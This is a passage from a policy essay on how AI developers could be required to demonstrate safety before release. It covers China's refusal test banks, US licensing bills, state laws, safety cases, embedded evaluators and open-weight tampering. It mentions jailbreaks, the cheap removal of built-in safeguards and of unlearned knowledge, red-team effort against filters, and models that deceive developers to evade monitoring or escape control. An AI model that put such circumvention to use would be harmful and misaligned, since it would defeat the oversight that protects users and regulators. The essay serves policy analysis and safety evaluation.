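The standard lists 31 risks, and providers write their own test questions about them. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions, which must cover every risk and every language and type of content the service offers. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and a third has at least 500 that it should answer. Providers update all three at least once a month.

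| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main bank, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers to the main bank, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
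| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A model can't pass both of the last two tests by refusing every question or by answering every one. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health, so a provider can't pass by training its model to decline every question about Chinese politics.

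### Separate rules for the model and the service

The standard has one chapter on the model and another on the service built around it. The 90% pass mark is in the model chapter and applies to "model-generated content", defined as the model's direct output before any other processing. A provider therefore can't pass by filtering the answers. The requirement to refuse certain questions is in the same chapter, although the 2024 document had placed it among the measures for the service. The required refusal rates are in an appendix, among the tests of the model's output. The definition of direct output does not expressly mention refusals, so a provider might argue that a refusal by a filter should count.

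The chapter on the service requires added safeguards. Providers must screen what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited material, employ people to monitor the service, and handle complaints. The 2024 document called for measures such as suspension after three prohibited entries in a row or five in a day, but providers now set and announce their own limits. If the model runs on a phone or another personal device, a separate module must check its output against a list of keywords and update the list whenever the device is online.

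China requires both built-in and added safeguards, and measures the model's output without the filters. It does not test what happens after someone fine-tunes the model, although providers must repeat their assessment after an important update. The 2025 standard is written for organisations that offer a service to the public, so it may not apply to a developer that only publishes weights. The 2024 document partly covered this gap by requiring a provider that built on another company's model to choose one that had already been filed, but the 2025 standard omits that rule.

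### Strengths and weaknesses of fixed pass marks

With a fixed pass mark, every company knows in advance what it has to achieve, which it cannot know from the European Union's phrase "reasonable and adequate". Checking whether a model passes also takes little work. For a text model, people have to judge at least 4,000 training items and 1,600 answers. At two minutes each, this takes one person about 187 hours, or less than five weeks of work, so a small company can do the check and an authority can repeat it.

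The pass marks are modest. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass, and samples of this size are too small to measure rare failures reliably. A model can also pass despite failing completely on one subject. If the bank of questions to refuse has the minimum of 500, with 20 on terrorism, a random sample of 300 will include about 12 of those 20. The pass mark allows 15 mistakes, so a model that answered every terrorism question but refused all the others would usually pass. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but it would need larger samples.

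Companies can also train their models to pass the test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, but does not require different questions for the final assessment. MLCommons keeps its official prompts secret to prevent this. The monthly updates help a little, but the provider writes those questions too. An authority could get much better evidence from the same test by writing its own secret questions.

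The most serious objection is to what the tests measure. The list of risks begins with inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and includes harming the national image as well as promoting violence or pornography, all of which count towards the same score. A model could improve its score by following the political rules more closely while still producing pornography just as readily, and the total would not show this. The list does not name biological or chemical weapons. The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to these weapons, and to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but set no tests for these risks.

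Another country could copy China's use of sampling and pass marks without the political content, since these work for any list of risks. But the Chinese example shows that whoever writes the list decides what "safe" means, and American critics of government approval have a similar worry.

### Federal control without a licensing law

American developers can voluntarily submit new models for evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing and points out that companies can stop cooperating at any time.

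The government can also use export controls to stop a model. On 12 June 2026, it issued a directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 worldwide. According to Sexton, another company had found a jailbreak and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or what had made the model safe. One jailbreak was weak grounds for singling out a model, because the UK AI Security Institute had reported universal jailbreaks in every system it examined.

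OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. It argues that this formalised a practice of government approval.

The White House has since reached an agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. But the agreement is not binding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

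### Proposals that require a test before release

The federal proposals of 2026 differ most in what happens if the government does nothing. Under a licensing system, the developer can't release a model until the government approves it, but if the government can only block releases, the developer can go ahead unless the government intervenes in time.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system for advanced models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, see it as a formal version of what the administration already does. Private verification organisations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and CAISI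 could limit how quickly a company's models become more capable. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the bills but point out that most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

Third Way's memo also calls for CAISI or licensed private verifiers to judge, before each frontier release, whether the model is safe to release. Models that failed could not be released. Sexton wants such decisions to be temporary and reversible where possible, and wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get new models first. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published its *AI Threat Prevention Act* on 4 December. The act would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

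The strictest proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, goes beyond individual releases. It would prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and would pause advanced development until a new federal regulator had a process for reviewing models.

### Proposals that let the government intervene

Senate negotiators considered a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) explains that the government could block certain models and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court.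 The negotiators had not settled who would run the tests or how much power the government would have. By late September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act is a House bill from July that its sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since revised. The July version would require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities, restrictions and risks by the time they release it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Licensed private verifiers would oversee the largest developers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. Sexton objects that nobody would have to decide before a release whether to block it.

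Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, has a similar design and a high bar for intervention. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine a developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

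An Anthropic spokesperson called these "sensible policies". In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) objected to letting technology firms decide how many deaths are acceptable. The word "imminent" may be a bigger problem than the number of deaths. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that could help with a biological weapon, an attacker might need months to remove the safeguards and use it. The risk might therefore not be imminent on the day of release, even though blocking the model after that day would do little good.

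A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a stricter plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Some of these controls would apply before a model was ready for release.

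| Proposal | What a developer would show | To whom | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Reasonable steps against catastrophic harm | The commerce secretary, on request | The government, subject to a court challenge |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | A report on each model, and its safety practices | The public and licensed verifiers | The commerce secretary, by emergency order |
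| Anthropic's draft | Its practices and models, at periodic evaluations | Registered private evaluators | The government, for imminent risks of three kinds |
| Amodei's plan | Risk assessments and models open to testing | Outside testers and evaluators inside the company | The government, by blocking risky training |
| Third Way's memo | That the model is safe to release | CAISI or licensed verifiers | The body that does the vetting |
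| AI Threat Prevention Act | Results of independent safety tests | Independent testers | The ban itself, for the most dangerous systems |
| MONITOR Act | That the model qualifies for a licence | Private verifiers and a new regulator | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | That the model meets government standards | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary |

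These proposals target catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, so most would not cover a small image generator that makes fake nude images of real people. US federal law deals with such images mainly after someone has made them. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including fakes, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request.

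### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three US states already regulate the largest developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups their laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's own account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. None of the laws requires a developer to get the state's approval before releasing a model.

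California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework, gives all frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, as the trade publication The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

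Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Until then, the public mostly has to take a company's word that it follows its framework. Even an audited company could follow a weak framework, unless the auditor also judged whether the framework was good enough.

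The definitions limit these laws too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that in California and New York, a catastrophic risk has to involve deaths, serious injuries or property damage from a single incident. Thousands of separate fake nudes would not qualify, however great the total harm. But a critical safety incident can include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, which an early federal draft left out.

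Congress could still replace these laws. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and Anthropic's bill would override some of them. If a law like the Senate draft passed before 2028, the Illinois audits might never take place. The MONITOR, SAFE AI and revised FRONTIER bills would leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues regard as a remarkable political shift.

### Would approval take too long?

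The simplest objection to approval before release is delay. Developers release new models every few months, while government agencies can take years to decide. Sexton cites the Food and Drug Administration, which in June 2026 approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. Delay is harmful when a model could help researchers find treatments or help defenders fix software before attackers exploit it.

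Supporters reply that a review could be short and give trusted users early access. The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show that outside testing can fit into a normal release schedule. SecureBio's report of weak refusals, OpenAI's correction and the public release all fell within three weeks. But SecureBio is one specialist and tested one subject, while a regulator would have to cover several subjects for every leading developer. Sexton therefore wants CAISI to have at least $100 million a year. Without that money, a licensing law would probably create the backlog its critics predict.

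Approval would also delay American models more reliably than foreign ones. Sexton would apply it to any company that releases a frontier model in the United States, but Americans could still download weights published abroad. How much this matters depends on how far the best foreign open-weight models lag behind the models under review.

### Would approval become political?

Sexton supports mandatory vetting but argues against letting the executive branch decide on releases, because an official with that power could use it to punish a company or demand changes unrelated to safety. The government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 after the company had fallen out with the Department of War, but did not suspend OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable.

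The same episode supports the opposite conclusion, because the government stopped a model without any licensing law. A statute could require published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal, none of which protected Anthropic in June. This is a good argument against the view that rejecting approval would keep politics out, but it is less convincing as a defence of licensing in particular. A hostile official has to act visibly to suspend a model already on sale, but under licensing can do as much damage by leaving an application unanswered.

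Using private verifiers would somewhat reduce the White House's direct role in release decisions. But the verifiers would depend on fees from the companies they judge, and under the FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary would still make the final decision.

### Is a model enough like a drug?

General-purpose AI models differ from medicines, although supporters of approval often compare the two. A drug company tests a product for a stated use in a defined group of patients, and patients later take the same substance. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its developer may change the weights or the filters within weeks. Attackers also search for ways to make a model dangerous, which patients don't usually do with a drug.

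A regulator could narrow what it approves by testing a particular version of a product for a short list of severe harms and requiring new tests after an important change, as China already does. This works reasonably well for a hosted model because the company controls the version people use. If the weights are open, somebody else may fine-tune the model into a version that causes harm, so testing the original would not be enough.

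Sexton also lists cars among the products that the United States vets before sale, but American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards. The regulator tests some vehicles later and can order a recall. This system would avoid much of the delay and could suit a hosted chatbot, which its developer can withdraw within hours. It would work poorly for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them.

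### Would approval restrict free speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes courts suspicious of any rule that requires official permission before publication. Computer code can count as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that requiring a licence to export encryption source code was unconstitutional, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

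A law against releasing models that give effective help with biological weapons looks more like the second case. Model weights are also harder to treat as speech than source code, which programmers read and discuss. But a model's answers are ordinary text, and a regulator that graded them on politics, as China does in its tests, would almost certainly lose in an American court.

Whether US courts uphold a rule on release may depend as much on its form as on its subject. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a state film censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. A law modelled on drug approval puts the burden of proof on the developer. If judges treated the release of a model as publication, they might let the government block it by proving in court that the model was dangerous, but reject a licence that required the developer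 to prove the model safe.

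## How a duty to demonstrate safety could be designed

A law that requires developers to prove their models safe has to define what counts as proof. Lawmakers can require a particular design, such as safeguards built into the model's weights. They can require a result, such as a maximum rate of prohibited output on a stated test. Or they can require a process, in which the developer assesses the risks, documents its safeguards and lets an auditor check the records. China's standard uses all three approaches, while the European ban mainly requires a result and the American state laws mainly require a process.

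### Prescribing the design

The best argument for requiring built-in safeguards is that nobody has to keep them running. A software setting switched off Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers, which are an added safeguard, for some contractors for 11 months. If a developer instead removes documents before training, changing a setting can't restore them. Built-in safeguards also come with every copy of the model, including stolen ones, and an inspector can partly check them before release by sampling the training data.

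The main weakness of such a rule is that a safeguard's location is a poor guide to its strength. A developer could comply by training the model on a few thousand examples of refusals, and a customer's harmless fine-tuning might then undo that training. A rule written in 2024 might have made unlearning compulsory, a year before Che, Casper and colleagues found that every unlearning method they tested failed against some attacks. The rule could also stop a company from offering a model with virology knowledge to a vetted virology laboratory, however well the company filtered everyone else's access.

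### Prescribing the result

Someone whose face appears in a fake nude suffers the same harm whether a filter failed or the safeguards trained into the model did. A rule about results addresses that harm directly and lets each developer choose the cheapest safeguards that work. An authority can also repeat the developer's test with its own secret prompts.

However, the failure rate a developer must meet may be a poor measure of harm, because the number of failures also depends on how many prohibited requests a service receives. At a permitted rate of 0.1%, a service that receives 10,000 prohibited requests a year could deliver 10 prohibited pictures, while one that receives 10 million could deliver 10,000. A regulator could set stricter limits for larger services, but a developer may need millions of trials to demonstrate a very low rate.

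The conditions of the test matter at least as much as the pass mark. A tester should examine a hosted product with its filters on, as users encounter it, and again with them off, to find out how much harm could result if they failed. An open-weight model should be tested without filters, and again after a stated amount of fine-tuning. A rule that sets these conditions doesn't have to mention whether safeguards are built in or added, because models whose users can remove the filters are tested without them.

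### Prescribing the process

Some failures never show up in a test of the finished product. The setting that disabled Anthropic's classifiers affected only contractors and internal users, so a tester with a public account would have missed the problem, but an auditor with access to the company's systems might have found it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument about misbehaviour by models. A model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it, and preventing this depends heavily on procedures, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use.

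But a developer can follow every required step and still release an unsafe product. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that auditors don't yet have much to audit. AI companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This problem is smaller for sexual images, because a person can look at a picture and decide whether it breaks the rule. It would therefore make sense to judge image generators more by results, and to rely more on process for risks that nobody can measure well.

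### The order of measures in machinery safety

Engineers have ranked built-in safeguards above added ones for decades. Under ISO 12100, the international standard on machine safety, designers should first remove hazards through the design itself, then fit guards against the hazards that remain, and finally warn users about whatever is left. The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires the same order, and so does the regulation due to replace it in January 2027.

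Suppose two moving plates could crush a worker's hand. The designer might narrow the gap until a finger no longer fits. If the machine needs a wide gap, the designer can add a gate that stops the plates when opened. A warning label comes last because it works only if people read and obey it. For a generative model, the corresponding measures would be filtering the training data, adding classifiers and writing a usage policy, respectively.

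The comparison holds in several respects. The directive asks manufacturers to eliminate or reduce risks by design only "as far as possible", so a saw may keep its sharp blade if it has a good guard. Similarly, a chatbot needs knowledge of chemistry to teach it. The directive also requires that fixed guards be removable only with tools, a standard that Stable Diffusion's checker would not have met in spirit. Manufacturers must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

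Machinery law ranks safe design above added guards, but it is mainly concerned with people who want to avoid an accident. A worker may take off a guard to save time, but rarely wants to be hurt. The person who removes a model's safeguards often wants the harmful result, and somebody else suffers from it. Safe design is also easier to undo in a model than in a machine. Maiwald and colleagues restored a protein model's missing knowledge with about $50 of computing. And a machine's guard is within the worker's reach, while the filters on a hosted model run on the company's own computers. Those filters may therefore be harder to defeat than built-in safeguards, so a rule that always ranked built-in safeguards first would be wrong. The ranking suits open-weight models better, since their users can remove every filter and ignore every licence.

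Machinery law also has a category for incomplete products, "partly completed machinery", which includes a robot arm sold without a tool or a task. The manufacturer supplies assembly instructions and a declaration listing the safety requirements the arm already meets, and whoever builds it into a working machine is responsible for the safety of the whole. A developer that publishes weights could supply a similar declaration covering what it removed from the training data, how the model behaves without filters, and which safeguards a finished product would still need. This would help businesses that want to comply, but it would not stop someone who downloads the weights to make fake nudes.

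### A safety case for an image generator

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. Each operator has to explain why its own installation is safe, instead of completing an equipment checklist that an inspector wrote for all installations.

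*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for an imaginary AI assistant. The developer pays testers to get past the safeguards and measures how much effort it takes them. It then uses a risk model to estimate how many would-be attackers that much effort would deter, and how much harm would remain. Testing continues after launch. If testers find a quicker way past the safeguards, the estimated risk rises, and the developer has a chance to respond before it exceeds the acceptable limit.

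The same approach works for a hosted image generator that edits uploaded photographs (the figures here are invented). The company claims that over the next six months, fewer than 1% of users who try to digitally undress somebody they know in a photograph will succeed. The threat is an ordinary user who can reword a request and try again but can't change the software. According to its records, the company closes accounts after repeated blocked requests, within 20 attempts.

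To test the claim lawfully, the company uses photographs of adults who have agreed to take part. Testers who have had time to study the filters write 20,000 different requests. The request filter lets 2,000 through. The model, which the company trained on filtered data and then edited to suppress nudity, generates a prohibited picture for 80 of those. The picture checker stops 76 of the 80, so four reach a tester.

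Four failures in 20,000 trials is a rate of 0.02%, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.046%. The chance of at least one failure in 20 attempts is at most 20 times the chance for each attempt, whether or not the attempts are independent. It is therefore at most 20 × 0.046% = 0.92%. The claim narrowly holds, provided that real users are no better than the testers at finding weaknesses.

The company then repeats the test with each layer missing. It can't calculate these results from the earlier ones, because the layers may not fail independently.

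| Layers working | Prohibited pictures delivered, out of 20,000 requests | Users who succeed within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 4 | At most 0.4% |
| Request filter off | 60 | At most 6% |
| Picture checker off | 80 | At most 8% |
| Both filters on, but a model without built-in safeguards | 90 | At most 9% |
| Both filters off | 1,200 | About 71%, if attempts are independent |

The last column uses the measured rates without a margin for chance. Even so, losing any one layer could make the 1% claim false, so the company also needs evidence that it would notice a failed layer quickly and suspend photo editing until the layer was working again. The last row shows roughly what would happen if someone stole the weights or the company published them. The built-in safeguards contribute a great deal to the hosted product's safety, but they can't support the claim on their own.

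A good safety case also lists the conditions that make it void. This one would lapse if the company fine-tuned the model, loosened a filter's threshold or added video. It would also lapse if users started sharing a working method, or if complaints showed more successes than the tests predicted. It depends on the account limit, since a user who opened five accounts would have 100 attempts, and the upper bound would rise from 0.92% to 4.6%. It covers only adults, so the company would need a separate case for child sexual abuse material. The evidence for that case would be much weaker, because in most countries the company can't lawfully run the direct test.

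A safety case can create false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The employees who write a safety case for an image generator will usually want to release the product, so somebody else has to check it for errors and missed dangers.

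### Who checks the evidence

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make explicit safety claims, which outside evaluators working inside the company then try to verify or falsify. Two leading developers began admitting such evaluators in autumn 2026, on different terms.

Anthropic went first, in October, when it gave "employee-like" access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it shows the material to outsiders who publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors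 do. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what falls into them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR used its right to disagree with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was also allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

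A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions in another METR report, on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, which could help other developers move faster. White wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

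In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November that it had reached agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

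Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has only six weeks for its assessment pilot with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI declined. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, and Mowshowitz concludes that the arrangement falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

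Gyges (2026) goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that it isn't, because METR has close social ties to the company, too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't ask them to leave. METR's published disagreement shows that a voluntary arrangement can produce useful criticism, but not that the arrangement would survive a finding that threatened a major release.

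A statute could fix some of this by giving evaluators a right of access that the company can't revoke and requiring that the unredacted evidence go to a regulator bound by confidentiality. The regulator, rather than the developer, could then decide what to withhold from the public. It could also assign evaluators to companies, so that evaluators wouldn't lose their next contract over a harsh report. But legislation can't quickly supply enough experts. The present agreements also focus on whether models misbehave during training and internal use, and a small company with an image generator is unlikely to attract a team of six for four months. For such products, a standard test that an ordinary laboratory can run would be more realistic.

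### Whether open-weight models could comply

A duty to show that nobody can remove a model's safeguards would ban open-weight models, because no developer has met that standard. Hossain and colleagues broke the safeguards of all 21 models they attacked. In 2024 Howard made this objection to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. He distinguished releasing a model, which means handing over weights and code, from deploying it in a working system. Anyone can retrain a released model to do almost anything, so he argued that a law requiring released models to be safe would end large open-weight releases in California but would not affect companies that only host their models. He wanted lawmakers to regulate only deployment. He later added that, according to a state legislative committee, the bill's definitions were originally meant for systems.

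A ban would have drawbacks. Open weights let a hospital use a model while keeping its records on its own computers, and let researchers examine a model without the developer's permission. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that open weights also let people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect.

If open weights were exempt, a developer whose hosted image generator failed the test could publish the weights instead. It would save the cost of running filters, and anyone could still make the same pictures. Authorities can apply Howard's distinction to a company that deploys an undressing app because they can find the company, but they can't detect a person running the model at home until the pictures spread. If someone used a model to make a biological weapon, punishing them afterwards would be far too late.

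Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can control its risks. The US government took a more permissive view in 2024. In its *Recommendations*, the NTIA, which advises the president on telecommunications, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but advised the government to keep that option and set thresholds for using it. Restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open model, so the agency suggested tracking the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's arrival in closed models and its arrival in open ones. If the runway for cyber capabilities is six to seven months, as Epoch AI estimates, a bill that takes effect after 18 months is too slow.

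One way to avoid both extremes is to start with what the model can do once its safeguards are removed. If it would then add little danger, its developer could publish it without proving that the safeguards resist tampering. If it would give serious help with a biological weapon, the developer would have to show that removing the safeguards takes more than a stated amount of money, data and skill, or else keep the weights private. Supporters of such a rule should admit that, for the most capable models, it would amount to a ban on open release until better methods exist, because researchers can undo today's safeguards so easily. The rule would still leave most open-weight models alone, and any developer that could meet the requirement would be free to publish.

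The same rule would achieve little for fake nudes. Open image generators that can make them already exist, so almost any new one would add little danger by comparison, and standards would never rise. A better duty for these models would set a pass mark for ordinary use without filters. It would also require the developer to publish the results of a standard tampering test, with no pass mark at first. Buyers and regulators could then compare models, and a regulator could introduce a limit once some developers had shown they could meet it. The duty would have to cover small models too, because many image and video generators have fewer than 10 billion weights and a personal computer is enough to make a deepfake video, according to NTIA.

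Staged release can limit the harm from a wrong decision. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists several steps short of publication, including access for vetted researchers and downloads for approved users. A regulator could ask for more evidence at each step, and if an early stage went badly, there would still be time to stop. But every download creates another copy that someone could leak, and publication would still be irreversible.

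### Duties on whoever modifies a model

Lawmakers also have to decide when a person who changes a model becomes responsible for it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* explains that, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, this happens when the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a rough threshold, which is met when the changes use a third as much computing as training the original model did. SB 1047's sponsor proposed that the original developer would no longer be liable if the changes used more than 25%.

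The amount of computing used is a bad measure of whether someone has removed a safeguard. The fine-tuning that removed the official Chinese line from the Dolphin model, Howard's example, used less than 1/800 of the computing needed to reach the 25% threshold. The EU's new machinery regulation has a more suitable test. Someone who modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk in a way that calls for new protective measures, however little work it took. Applying this test to models would make a person who deliberately removes refusals responsible for the result. The original developer may still have its own duty to make refusals harder to remove.

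A business that fine-tunes a model for harmless purposes needs a lighter duty, such as repeating the original developer's refusal test before launch and restoring the safeguards if the score has fallen. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* advises developers to retest whatever a material change affects, including a change in the form of release. A regulator could also extend this advice to everyone in the chain. Changing a filter's threshold would then require a new test of the filter and of the whole product, but not another tampering test. Moving from a hosted service to published weights would require a new safety case, even if the weights stayed the same.

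An authority can enforce such duties only against people it can identify. Anonymous users can upload a stripped model under a new name, and modified versions often lose the original's restrictions when people upload them again. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, are therefore the most practical place to enforce the rules. They could require uploaders to name the parent model and supply the results of its refusal test, and could take down versions advertised as free of safeguards. People would still exchange stripped models privately, but fewer casual users would come across them.
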